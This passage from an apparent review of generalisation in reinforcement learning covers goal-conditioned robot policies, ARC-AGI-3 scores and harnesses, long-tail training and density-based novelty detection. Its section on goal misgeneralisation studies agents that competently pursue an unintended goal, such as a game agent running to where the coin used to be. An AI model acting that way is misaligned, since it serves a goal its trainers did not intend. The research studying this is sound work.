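Tests of this used a pushing task and a pick-and-place task. Training goals came from only one quadrant of the workspace, and test goals came from all four. The agent with built-in symmetry did better than an otherwise similar agent without it, and its results varied less between training runs. But both did worse than agents that had trained on goals from the whole workspace.

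The test is less strict than it sounds, because about a quarter of the test goals would fall inside the training quadrant if they were drawn uniformly. These agents also use *contrastive learning*, which trains the value function to give higher scores to states that the agent went on to reach than to states from other episodes. This treats reached states as goals, much as hindsight replay does, so if an object slid into another quadrant during training, the agent would have had some practice there.

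Building in symmetry also helps only when symmetry matters for the task. In a bin task where the goal's position hardly varied, a version without built-in symmetry did best.

Jung and colleagues address cases where nobody knows in advance how actions should change with the goal. Their policy starts from a demonstrated example, called the *anchor*, and learns how to adjust it for the new goal. Suppose the demonstrations cover goals from 0 to 30 centimetres to the right of a line, and the new goal is 20 centimetres to the left. The policy might choose an anchor whose goal was 10 centimetres to the right. The difference between the new goal and the anchor's goal, called the *residual*, is then 30 centimetres to the left. The demonstrations include both the anchor and pairs of goals 30 centimetres apart, so only the combination of anchor and residual is new.

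To predict what an unfamiliar combination requires, the policy assumes a simple interaction between the two parts:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(\text{residual})\; g_k(\text{anchor})$$

If $r$ is 1, this works like a multiplication table. Suppose anchor A gives an output of 2 with a small residual and 6 with a large one, while anchor B gives 5 with the small residual. The large residual triples A's output, so it should also triple B's, to 15. The additive rule from the previous section would give 9. A larger $r$ allows more complicated patterns but requires more known entries to determine them.

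This also limits which goals the method can be expected to reach. Training goals between 0 and 30 centimetres to the right differ by at most 30 centimetres, so combinations of familiar anchors and residuals only cover goals from 30 centimetres on the left to 60 on the right. All the held-out goals in the simulated experiments were within the equivalent limits. In the pushing task, for example, the training goals ran from 0 to 30 centimetres on one side, and the test goals covered the same distance on the other.

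The policy generates movements with *flow matching*, which starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps until they describe a short sequence of movements. The formula determines the direction of each step instead of producing the movement directly, because there may be several good movements whose average is bad. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths leads straight into it. With flow matching, different random starts can lead to different valid movements.

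The choice of anchor also affects success. The method first looks for demonstrations at a similar stage of the task, then chooses an anchor using a scoring network that has learned which anchors lead to accurate predictions. In one comparison, the success rate on unseen goals was 81 percent with this method and 66 percent with random selection.

Jung and colleagues tested the full method on five simulated tasks in seven settings. For each setting, they trained three copies of each policy and tested each copy on 100 starting situations with held-out goals. The table gives average success on those goals.

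| Policy | How it handles unseen goals | Given exact positions | Given camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow policy | No special assumption | 43% | 30% |
| Rotation-symmetric policy | A symmetry that the designers specify | 78% | 42% |
| Earlier bilinear method | Anchor and residual, with one predicted action | 86% | 58% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | Anchor and residual, with several possible actions | 96% | 79% |

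On trained goals, all four averaged at least 91 percent, so a test on familiar goals would hardly have distinguished them. Success also varied widely between tasks. Given exact positions, the rotation-symmetric policy solved every pushing test but only 27 percent of the tests in one version of a ball-carrying task. On that version, the Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded 99 percent of the time from camera images, but only 54 percent when the ball's starting position also varied.

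Switching to a transformer, a more powerful network, lowered the ordinary policy's success on unseen goals from 30 to 20 percent but raised the bilinear policy's from 59 to 69 percent. Success on trained goals stayed between 94 and 99 percent throughout. The extra flexibility evidently helped only when the network's structure also constrained its behavior outside the training range.

The method had less success on a real robot. The robot learned to insert a pipette into ten holes of a 32-hole rack, and the researchers then tested it on the other 22. The method succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, and the ordinary policy in 18 percent. On the mug task, the rates were 51 and 18 percent, with more failures when the plate was further from its demonstrated positions. These figures come from a single training run per method.

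### New combinations of familiar parts

An agent may know its starting point and its destination but never have travelled from one to the other. It then has to join parts of routes it knows, much as the household robot combines "move" and "cup". Researchers call this *stitching*. It works only if the first part leaves the agent somewhere the second part can begin.

For objects, the corresponding assumption is that recognising a thing and reaching for it are separate skills. Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) built this separation into how they described the goal in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*. They trained a simulated robot arm to grasp five objects, tested it on three others, and compared three ways of telling it which object to grasp.

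The simplest way to specify the target was a list of eight zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the target. The three positions for the held-out objects were always zero during training, so training never adjusted the weights connected to them. This policy grasped 13 percent of the trained objects and 20 percent of the held-out ones, so it had barely learned the task. With a picture of the target, success was 62 percent on trained objects and 28 percent on held-out ones.

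The third method used a *mask*, a black image with a white rectangle where the target appears in the robot's camera view. The robot succeeded 89 percent of the time on trained objects and 90 percent on held-out ones. The goal for a held-out object is still a white rectangle, the same kind of goal the policy was trained on.

These masks came from the simulator, which records the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to find the object itself. With masks from GroundingDINO, a pretrained detector that locates objects from a text description, success on held-out objects was 82 percent when the target was alone and 67 percent when two other objects were on the table. A policy that also trained with the detector's masks succeeded only 21 percent of the time, even on trained objects, because the masks sometimes marked the wrong object. All of these success rates come from the best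 training run, and contact with one side of the gripper counted as a grasp.

The mask therefore moves the problem of recognising a new object from the policy to the detector. The detector was trained on a huge collection of images, which may include objects that are new to the policy. But the mask doesn't help if the new object needs a different kind of grasp, since the rectangle only shows where the object is and roughly how large it looks.

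### When nobody states the goal

Many reinforcement learning agents receive rewards but no description of their goal, and observers have to infer the goal they end up pursuing from their behaviour. Suppose a robot has earned rewards only for fetching a red cup, and it now finds a red bowl and a blue cup. Fetching red things and fetching cups would have earned the same reward in training, so the rewards cannot determine which object it will choose. The same problem arises when two labelling rules agree on every training example.

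The robot shows *goal misgeneralisation* if it skilfully fetches the bowl when its trainer wanted a cup. Brown and Young (2026) define this as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs outside the training distribution, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that drops everything it picks up doesn't meet this definition, because it is incompetent. In the best-known example, a game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, even after the researchers moved the coin.

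Whether a choice counts as misgeneralisation depends on what the trainer intended, which may not appear in the training data. Brown and Young therefore ask more generally which goals agents pursue in new situations and how these goals depend on their training.

Their agents learned to navigate small mazes using only an image of the maze. They earned 1 point for reaching the target object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The twelve possible targets combined three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one target each, then eight copies of each agent trained on a different second target, making 108 agents in total. Each training maze contained one object, so the agents never had to choose between two.

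The test mazes each contained two objects. An additional colour and two additional shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which makes 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young then gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The agents were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to rank objects. The scores came from the same agent's other choices, so this result does not show that training history predicts an agent's goals.

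Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross would tend to favour a blue cross over a red ring. Previous research has found a similar preference in convolutional networks, which these agents use to process images, so agents with a different design might behave differently.

Earlier goals also kept influencing agents after they had trained on a second one. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training raises the values of the target's features until their total reaches a fixed level, $T$.

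Suppose an agent trains first on a red cross, and "red" and "cross" each end up with a value of $T/2$. It then trains on a red ring. "Red" already provides half of the required total $T$, so "red" and "ring" share the other half equally. "Red" rises to $3T/4$, and "ring" gets only $T/4$ instead of the $T/2$ it would have got if the agent had started from scratch. "Cross" stays at $T/2$. In this simplified calculation, the agent now values the red cross at $5T/4$ and the red ring at $T$, so it prefers its old target to its new one.

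In the complete model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model uses 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Unlike the ratings, it predicts preferences from training history. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a particular training history from chance.

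### Working out the goal of a game

During the test, the maze agents could not discover what their trainer wanted. Players can discover the goal in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then carry out a plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135 environments.

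The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs ten times as many actions therefore gets 1 percent for the level, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

The best AI score at launch was close to zero. The Decoder reported 0.37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while an April revision of the foundation's paper gave 0.50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness. It could have earned that score by using about a quarter more actions than the human baseline on every level, or by matching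 the baseline on some levels and failing others.

The same model scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. A *harness* is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's actions back, and determines what the model can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed to manage its models' working memory.

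Memory matters here because the model's parameters do not change during a game. Anything it learns about the goal has to stay in its current input. For example, if the model finds that touching a blue square opens a door and the harness then discards its reasoning, it may have to work out the connection again on the next move.

The effect had already been large for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6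 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

It is debatable whether a score achieved with such help still measures the model's own ability. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to all customers and not developed for this benchmark, but he rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. In a test with Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. General memory features don't reveal what any particular game is about, so the 99.9 percent score is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can work out unstated goals when it can keep track of what it has learned. The 62.7 percent score is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores in late October.

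The games may also have become more familiar since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it trained on the test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

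## Learning from situations that seldom occur

The household robot has followed the instruction "lift the candle snuffer" before, but only about 25 times in 100,000 episodes. Whether it can lift a snuffer now depends on how much it learned from those episodes and how much of that it has retained.

### Why training on averages neglects the tail

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward over all episodes, and supervised learning minimises the average loss over all examples. In either case, each object counts in proportion to its probability. The *gradient*, which determines how an update changes the network, splits up in the same way:

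$$\nabla J = \sum_k p(k)\,\nabla J_k$$

Here $J_k$ is the average reward in episodes about object $k$. The cup comes up 2,500 times as often as the snuffer, so if their gradients were equally large, the cup would have 2,500 times as much influence on the network.

This imbalance shrinks during training. Once the robot lifts nearly every cup, the cup's gradient falls towards zero and the snuffer contributes more of the gradient that remains. But that gradient is small, so the robot learns slowly. And if a change that helps with snuffers makes the robot even slightly worse with cups, the average will favour the cup.

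The robot also has to estimate the gradient from a small batch of episodes. With 32 episodes in a batch, only about one batch in 125 contains a snuffer, where it makes up 1/32 of the episodes, or 125 times its proper share. The snuffer contributes nothing to the other 124 batches, so the estimate is right on average but far off in every batch.

The robot makes more than a hundred updates about other objects between one snuffer episode and the next. Suppose each snuffer episode closes a fifth of the gap between the robot's success rate and 100 percent, and the updates in between undo half of what it has learned about snuffers. Its success rate will settle at about a third just after a snuffer episode and a sixth just before the next one, however long training continues. Without forgetting, it would pass 99 percent after 21 snuffer episodes, so more data solves the problem of rarity only for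 a learner that retains what it learns.

An agent can also make the imbalance worse through its own choices. Chan and colleagues point out that if one goal yields reward more often than others, the agent may keep pursuing it and never learn when the others would do so. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training objective for a related problem, in which excellent attempts are possible but rare and a common, moderately good behaviour can displace them. In one of its experiments, a model has to optimise code and could take a safe but inferior shortcut.

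### Rare events with large consequences

An agent learning from ordinary experience may see too few rare events to estimate its prospects accurately. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) raise this concern in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, giving the examples of a gust of wind that rolls a robot over and a broken link in a computer network. They consider events that happen whatever the agent does, and they count an event as rare only if it also has a large effect on the value function.

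A simplified version of one of their tests shows the problem. Suppose each step usually gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving 10,000 instead. The average reward is about 11 per step. Over 1,000 steps, however, an agent has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the large reward, in which case it will estimate the average at 1. If it sees the large reward twice, it will estimate about 21.

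Their remedy is to make the event more frequent in a simulator and then correct for this with importance weights, the same density ratios that can predict a robot's failure rate in a new house. If the event's true probability is $\varepsilon$ and its probability in the simulator is $\hat\varepsilon$, the weights are

$$w_{\text{rare}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\hat\varepsilon}, \qquad w_{\text{normal}} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\hat\varepsilon}$$

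If the simulator produces the event half the time, each large payment counts as 20 and each ordinary one as about 2. The average is still 11, but each sample now differs from it by only 9, instead of being 10 too low or almost 10,000 too high.

The best simulated probability is the event's share of the total value. Here the rare payment contributes 10 of the 11 points, so the simulator should produce it with probability 10/11. Every weighted sample then equals 11, and the noise disappears. In realistic problems some noise remains because the rewards vary. The best probability also isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts at one half and adjusts as it estimates how much the rare and normal states contribute.

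Frank and colleagues first tested their method on randomly generated problems with ten ordinary states and one rare one. It had lower errors than standard temporal-difference learning, even when they gave the standard method 2,300 times as many steps of experience. It also did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that required knowledge of, and control over, every transition probability in the simulator.

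They then estimated the value of a simple plan for a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and because the network had no spare routes, any failure would cut off some traffic and incur large penalties. The algorithm raised the simulated rate to about one failure per link every 54 days and quickly reached a stable estimate. The standard method eventually reached the same value, but much more slowly and with large fluctuations. The difference in speed mattered because each training episode simulated ten years of traffic.

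To use the method, researchers must know in advance which events are rare and how probable they really are, and they need a simulator that can change how often those events occur. The method also only evaluates a fixed policy, so finding a better one requires other methods.

Importance weighting makes the estimate of the average more accurate without changing the average itself. This suits a network operator who wants to minimise total cost. It does little to help the robot learn to lift the snuffer, which brings no more reward than lifting the cup and would still count for 1/2,500 as much after weighting. An engineer who wants the robot to lift all fifty objects equally well has to change the objective or find some other way to help the robot learn about the rare ones.

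### Three simulated worlds with a long tail

Chan and colleagues at DeepMind built three environments to measure how poorly agents handle rare cases. They trained agents on Zipfian distributions and tested them first with every case equally likely, then on only the rarest 20 percent.

In the Playroom's lifting task, each room contains three of the fifty objects, and the instruction names one of the three. Lifting any object ends the episode, so an agent that picks at random succeeds a third of the time. The distribution of objects is much steeper than the household's, with an exponent of 3 rather than 2. The most common object has an 83 percent chance of coming up on the first draw, and the least common has a chance of about one in 150,000.

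The fiftieth object appears more often than this suggests because the three objects in a room must be different. Once the most common object has taken one place, it cannot take another, so the others are more likely to fill the remaining two. The fiftieth object therefore appears in about one room in 8,200. The instruction names it in a third of those rooms, or about one episode in 25,000.

The Gridworld is a set of twenty flat maps, each with nine rooms and twenty objects. A picture in the corner of the agent's view shows which object to find. The objects never move and the agent always starts in the same place, so it can succeed by memorising a route to each object. The map and the target each follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 2. The test uses the four rarest objects on each of the four rarest maps, and these sixteen combinations together make up about one training episode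 in 18,000.

The Labyrinth consists of thirty existing tasks in a three-dimensional world, including mazes, laser tag and memory tests. Its exponent of 1 makes the imbalance much milder. The most common task takes up about 25 percent of training and the rarest about 0.8 percent.

The table gives the results for IMPALA, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Labyrinth scores are relative to human performance, and the others are success rates.

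| Task | Exponent | As in training | All cases equally likely | Rarest 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | 2 | 0.99 (common objects only) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gridworld | 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Labyrinth | 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The agent's score of 0.59 on the lifting task is what it would get by knowing the right object 38 percent of the time and guessing otherwise. Its score across all fifty objects was only slightly better, at 0.65, so it had also failed to learn many objects outside the rarest ten. Its training score was nearly perfect despite this because the two most common objects accounted for 94 percent of first draws.

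Performance drops most clearly on the rarest situations in the Gridworld. In the Labyrinth, the agents did no worse on rare tasks than on all tasks weighted equally. Tasks are harder to compare than objects because they differ in difficulty, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the order of task frequencies reversed. The pattern was similar, with scores of 0.45 on the training distribution, 0.31 on all tasks and 0.35 on the rare ones.

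Two other algorithms also did worse on rare objects than in training. R2D2, which learns from stored experience, scored 0.51 on rare objects in the lifting task, and V-MPO scored 0.40, barely above chance. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between algorithms, since they trained each agent only three times and had trouble finding good settings for V-MPO. They add that scores might have kept improving slowly with longer training.

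### Does acting make rarity harder?

A supervised learner can't skew its own data through its actions, so Chan and colleagues expected it to handle rare objects better than an agent. They tested this with a simpler task in the Playroom. An agent faced two objects and had to walk to the one named in the instruction, while a classifier had to predict from the first image whether that object was on the left or the right.

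The agent and the classifier were both perfect on the training distribution. On rare objects, the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64, where guessing would give about 0.5. Their learning curves were also very similar. The agent may have made up for its skewed experience by seeing each object from many distances and angles as it moved. The similar results suggest that the skewed data caused most of the difficulty, since the classifier had nearly the same trouble without having to choose actions.

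### Rare objects in new combinations

In the putting task, the instruction names one of three objects and one of two places to put it. The task combines rarity with novelty, much like moving the candle snuffer to the tray, because agents practised lifting all fifty objects but putting only the ten most common ones.

IMPALA succeeded with 49 percent of the rare objects, compared with 99 percent of the common ones it had practised placing. Choosing the object and the place at random would succeed about one time in six. The agents had evidently learned some general skill of putting things down, because a skill tied to the ten practised objects would not have carried over to the rare ones.

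This is lower than the 59 percent for lifting rare objects, even though the putting task used a milder exponent, which made the fiftieth object come up on a first draw about 37 times as often as in the lifting task. The agents also succeeded with common objects, which suggests that they had no trouble with the movement itself. The need to form a new combination is therefore a plausible reason for the lower score, but the published results are not enough to determine how much it contributed. Determining that would require testing whether the same agents could lift the rare objects, and separately testing them on putting common objects that they had lifted but never put anywhere.

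### Showing known rare cases more often

If the data have labels that identify the rare cases, the simplest remedy is to train on those cases more often or give them more weight. One common scheme draws examples from class $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples in the class. Setting $q$ to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 makes all classes equally likely. Unlike importance weighting, this deliberately changes the objective.

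Repeating the rare examples makes them count for more but adds no information. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested the scheme on a simulated robot arm that learned ten tasks from human demonstrations, with 46 demonstrations of the most common task and five of the rarest. Averaged over all tasks, the robot succeeded 26.5 percent of the time with the original proportions and 27.1 percent with $q$ at 0.25, which raised the rarest task's share of training from 3 to 8 percent. Two intermediate settings gave 25.1 percent.

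Zhu and colleagues conclude that seeing the rare demonstrations more often does not help with the rare tasks. The averages alone don't quite prove this, because they include the common tasks, and a loss on those could have hidden a gain on the rare ones. But it is plausible that repetition doesn't help, because five demonstrations of putting a wine bottle on a rack show only five starting positions, even if each is repeated a hundred times.

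To find where the robot failed, the researchers then compared it with a second robot that had about 40 demonstrations of every task, and split each attempt into approaching the object and doing the rest. On the seven rare tasks, having fewer demonstrations made failure about four times as likely during the approach, but only 1.6 times as likely afterwards. Success on one task, putting a bowl on a cabinet, fell from 52 percent to zero, mostly because the robot no longer reached the bowl.

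The first robot also had fewer demonstrations in total, 154 compared with the second robot's 435, so imbalance alone does not explain these drops. Success fell from 79 to 57 percent even on the most common task, for which both robots had the same 46 demonstrations. The first robot had probably missed useful practice from similar tasks.

Zhu and colleagues reuse demonstrations of common tasks to help a robot learn rare ones. Approaching a bottle is much like approaching a bowl, so they take the part of a demonstration in which the arm moves towards a bowl, replace the bowl in the images with a wine bottle, and label the result "approach the wine bottle". This gives the robot new positions to learn from. They report that the method works in simulation and on a real robot, though the engineer still has to know which tasks are rare.

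Often nobody has identified the rare examples. A photograph collection might label both candlesticks and candle snuffers as "candle equipment". Because that label has thousands of pictures, a scheme that weights classes by their number of examples will leave its weight unchanged or even reduce it, and the snuffers will remain as rare as before. Measuring accuracy class by class won't reveal the problem either. Chan and colleagues note that this problem, called *hidden stratification*, can have serious consequences in medical imaging, where a common diagnosis may include a rare subtype. They therefore reject manual reweighting as a solution to the Labyrinth and suggest that an agent should rely on things it can observe, such as its own errors.

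### Finding rare cases without labels

In *Prioritised replay*, an agent stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly, giving priority to the parts it predicted worst. The error is the difference between the value the agent expected and the sum of the reward it got and the discounted value of the next state. If an agent expected 0.99 for lifting a cup and received 1, its error is 0.01. If it expected 0.3 for the snuffer and received 1, its error is 0.7, which could bring that experience back seventy times as often.

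In the putting task, prioritised replay raised R2D2's score on rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44. It raised the score across all objects by about as much, from 0.51 to 0.61, so the benefit was not specific to rare ones. Making the priorities steeper changed little. Prioritised replay doesn't need anyone to identify the rare cases, but it can only replay experience still in the buffer, and a large error is an imperfect guide to what is worth learning.

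A different approach gives the network more to learn from each appearance. The lifting task provides a single reward at the end of an episode, which concerns only the object the agent lifted. Chan and colleagues added a *reconstruction loss*, which trains the network to reproduce the current image and instruction from the agent's internal memory. This provides an error signal for every pixel in every frame. The agent also learns something about the fiftieth object whenever that object is in the room, which happens three times as often as the instruction names it.

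This addition raised IMPALA's score on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66 for lifting and from 0.49 to 0.58 for putting. The lifting score across all objects hardly changed, so the benefit in lifting went mainly to rare objects. In the Gridworld, reconstructing the image raised the score on rare cases from 0.24 to 0.29 and the overall score from 0.69 to 0.80. Gains in the Labyrinth were small, perhaps because telling objects apart matters less there. Another self-supervised method, which predicts the network's own encodings instead of the image, reduced the rare Gridworld score to 0.03, although the researchers had not tuned it for the task. Reconstruction does not require knowing which cases are rare, but it left most of the gap between common and rare cases.

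A third approach protects rare experiences from later updates by storing them outside the network's weights. It follows a neuroscience theory that the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences while the cortex slowly learns general patterns. An agent with an *episodic memory* of this kind could in principle recall its one encounter with a snuffer after thousands of encounters with cups.

The agent then needs some way to decide what to store. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* trains a network to recognise that an image and a distorted copy of it belong together. The network usually takes longer to learn this for images it seldom sees, so the method keeps a running average of each image's loss:

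$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the latest loss and $\beta$ determines how much older losses count. The agent stores the images with the highest averages in its episodic memory, along with the state of its short-term memory at the time. When it later sees something similar, it retrieves the closest stored entries and feeds a weighted blend of them back into its network.

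The researchers tested the method on smaller versions of the Gridworld and the Labyrinth and on a new three-dimensional world. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Gridworld, all cases | Gridworld, rarest | 3D world, rarest | Labyrinth, rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 41 | 0 | 33 | 5 |
| With episodic memory | 51 | 25 | 43 | 23 |
| With image matching, but random storage | 52 | 25 | 43 | 28 |
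| With image matching and storage of rare states | 66 | 25 | 56 | 32 |

The smaller Gridworld had ten maps with ten objects each, so its rarest cases were two objects on each of two maps. A score of 25 percent therefore means the agent learned one of these four cases. Plain episodic memory already achieved this, and selecting rare states for storage did not improve the score. It did help with moderately rare cases, which explains the higher overall score. The score on the rarest cases also depended heavily on how many stored entries the agent retrieved at a time. It learned none of the four cases with 2 or 8 entries, two with 16, and one with 32.

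The other two environments provide better evidence that choosing rare states helps, although the smaller Labyrinth had only six tasks, so its rarest fifth was about one task. The agent used the loss to infer which states were rare, but the loss can also stay high for an image that is common and hard to recognise.

*Latent learning* (2025) suggests that episodic memory also helps because an agent can later use a stored experience for a different purpose, while knowledge in a network's weights may remain tied to the task where the network learned it. If so, an agent that remembered lifting a snuffer might be able to use that memory the first time it has to move one to the tray.

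### Generating rare driving scenes

All of these methods depend on the rare cases that occur in training. In driving, there may be very few, because recorded traffic is mostly uneventful. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a system that creates dangerous scenes in a simulator and trains a driving policy on them.

ADV-0 sets up a contest between the driving policy and an attacker that controls another vehicle. The attacker starts with a model of ordinary traffic, which proposes several paths the other vehicle could take. It then favours paths on which the policy would earn little reward:

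$$P_{\text{attack}}(y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\, e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

Here $y$ is a path and $J(y)$ is the reward the policy would receive if the other vehicle took that path. The temperature, $\tau$, determines how strongly the attacker prefers damaging paths. Suppose one driver in a thousand cuts in sharply, and this reduces the policy's reward by 5 points. With $\tau$ at 1, the odds of a cut-in are multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148, so it occurs in about one scene in eight.

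Simulating every proposed path would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates the policy's reward by comparing each path with the policy's recent routes in the same scene. It then trains the attacker on pairs of paths, raising the probability of the one that lowers the policy's reward more. The attacker has to keep learning as the policy improves, because once the policy can handle sharp cut-ins, for example, practising more of them has little value. The attacker targets the policy's whole reward, so it also finds failures other than crashes, such as stalling at a junction.

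The researchers trained driving policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms and compared several sources of training scenes. The table gives average crash rates on ordinary recorded traffic and on attacks from SAGE, a scene generator that none of the policies had trained against.

| Training scenes | Recorded traffic | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 33.9% |
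| Attacks that follow fixed rules | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| CAT, an earlier method that aims for collisions | 18.3% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 without further training of the attacker | 16.7% | 27.0% |
| Full ADV-0 | 15.9% | 26.3% |

The gains on SAGE attacks suggest that the policies learned to handle more than ADV-0's own attacks. Most of the improvement over CAT came from targeting the policy's whole reward, and updating the attacker during training added less. ADV-0 also reduced crashes in ordinary traffic, so in this case training on rare scenes did not make the policies worse in common ones.

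The researchers also selected dangerous or unusual scenes from real driving records and replayed them in the simulator. When the surrounding traffic could react, the rate of near misses was 63 percent after training with ADV-0, compared with 83 percent for CAT and 90 percent for training on recorded traffic alone. No policy drove a real car, and the researchers say extending the method to camera images would be difficult.

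ADV-0 has a mathematical lower bound on performance in real traffic, but the bound is too loose to be much use as a safety guarantee. The bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between generated and ordinary traffic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty exceeds the highest possible value unless the two kinds of traffic are almost identical. They are unlikely to be, because the attacker is useful for making generated traffic different.

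ADV-0's designers don't have to list the rare scenes, but they do have to supply a simulator, a reward function and a realistic traffic model. The traffic model also limits which scenes the attacker can create. Because the formula multiplies by the path's original probability, it can make a one-in-a-thousand manoeuvre frequent, but it can't produce a manoeuvre that has zero probability under the traffic model.

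## How a system tells a rare input from a new one

The household robot should lift a rare object on the table, such as a candle snuffer, but stop and ask for help with a new one, such as a jukebox. Estimating how probable an object was in training and flagging anything below a threshold doesn't reliably separate the two. Snuffers and jukeboxes may both fall below the threshold, and some inputs that never occurred in training get higher probability estimates than the training data.

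### Why the likeliest point may never occur

A *density model* learns how probability is spread over possible inputs. A continuous measurement has zero probability of taking any exact value, so the model outputs a density, or probability per unit volume.

Suppose an input consists of 100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its log density is

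$$\log p(x) = -50\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the origin, the point where all 100 measurements are zero. The density is highest at the origin. In a typical sample, each squared measurement averages 1, so $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is about 100 and the distance is about 10. The log density there is 50 nats lower than at the origin (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), which makes the density about $5\times10^{21}$ times lower.

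Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. Fewer than one in ten trillion comes within 5 units of it, because there is so little space there. A thin shell at distance 10 has $10^{99}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 1, which far outweighs the lower density at distance 10.

A detector that only looks for low density would therefore give its best score to an input that should raise suspicion. If a camera broke and sent a uniformly grey picture, the picture could sit right at the peak of the density. The *typical set* avoids this mistake. It contains the inputs whose surprise, $-\log p(x)$, is close to the average surprise, or entropy, $H$:

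$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon$$

In the example, this set is a shell at a distance of about 10 from the origin. The standard deviation of surprise across samples is about 7 nats, so the origin is about seven standard deviations less surprising than average.

### House numbers and animals

Image models behave similarly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Glow is a *normalizing flow*, a network that converts an image into numbers resembling random noise through steps it can exactly reverse. This lets it calculate the density of any image.

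The average surprise was 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so a house-number image was on average about 3,300 bits less surprising than a photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect also appeared in two other kinds of density model, and stopping training early did not prevent it.

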